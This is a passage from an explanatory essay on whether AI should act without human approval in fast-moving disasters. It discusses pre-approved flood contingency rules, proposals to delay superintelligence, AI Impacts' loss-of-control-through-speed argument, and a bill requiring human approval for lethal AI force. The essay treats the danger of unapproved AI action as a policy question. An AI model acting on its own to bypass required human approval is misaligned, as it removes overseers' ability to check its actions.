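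Faster tools can even give her more time to think. If the other steps were ten times as fast, she could spend half an hour on the decision and the alert would still go out after 37 minutes instead of 75. This works because the deadline depends on the river. But if an intruder could copy a company's files in ten minutes, a response that took seven minutes without approval would be too late if approval added another five.

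A fast AI can also help people make decisions before they become urgent. In the spring, it could draft an alert for each likely flood, which officials could then agree on. During a flood, it could suggest a plan an hour ahead, such as closing the bridge and warning the campsite if the gauge upstream passes four metres before midnight. The officer could approve the plan in advance, and a computer could carry it out if she had no time to act when the water rose.

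Approving contingency rules in advance would shorten approval without giving the AI freedom to act, but only for events that a person or program had identified beforehand. Officials would also have to read the rules the AI drafted. If it produced 500 and a committee approved them in an afternoon, the county would still be approving rules without properly reviewing them, only in April instead of July.

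### Deadlines that people set

People may be able to slow the development of AI, which they can't do with a storm or a flood. This matters because part of the case for letting AI act without approval is that AI will change the world so quickly that only AI can keep up. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments and companies could agree on a delay like that, it would be a less drastic remedy than letting AI act on its own.

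AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* starts from the same prediction as the general claim but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if events become too fast for people to take part in choosing the future, the result is likely to be bad by human standards. On this view, letting AI act without people means accepting the danger that speed creates.

Slowing down would require rivals to cooperate, and it wouldn't help against an attack already under way. We can't tell from the timeline of a flood whether rivals would cooperate, because that depends on politics and trust.

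### Need not, should not, and not anywhere

The most modest of three conclusions readers could draw from the disaster evidence is that AI need not act alone in most disasters. This assumes that other disasters resemble the ones investigators have studied, and that agencies will adopt remedies short of autonomous AI. Kerr County, for example, didn't follow the plan it had. If a county won't pay for a night officer or agree on a rule, the realistic alternative to an autonomous AI may be that nobody makes a decision. The evidence is also mostly about warnings, so the conclusion may not hold for search and rescue.

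A stronger conclusion is that AI should not act alone. Suppose an AI could send the right alert five minutes before a duty officer would, with no more false alarms. Being able to manage without the AI would not give the county a reason to refuse the earlier alert. Opponents of autonomy would also have to argue that it does some harm that outweighs the time saved, such as spreading one model's mistakes across hundreds of counties, or that some decisions belong to people whatever the results.

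Someone could support the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act on the second ground without believing that people aim better than machines. Three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the bill in July 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) explains that the bill would keep military commanders responsible for any force that involves AI, and require human oversight or approval when the force is meant to kill. In a disaster, it's harder to argue that only a person may decide to wake a street with a warning than that only a person may decide which of two stranded households a single boat should rescue first.

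Evidence from floods and fires can't establish the broadest conclusion, that AI doesn't need to act alone in any field. Every other field would also have to allow enough time for approval or be predictable enough for people to write rules beforehand. A single counterexample would refute this conclusion. A cyberattack's speed alone wouldn't make it a counterexample, because a simple rule can disconnect a computer in milliseconds. The attack would have to be too fast for a person and too unfamiliar for a rule, and the AI would have to handle such attacks reliably enough that letting it act did more good than harm.
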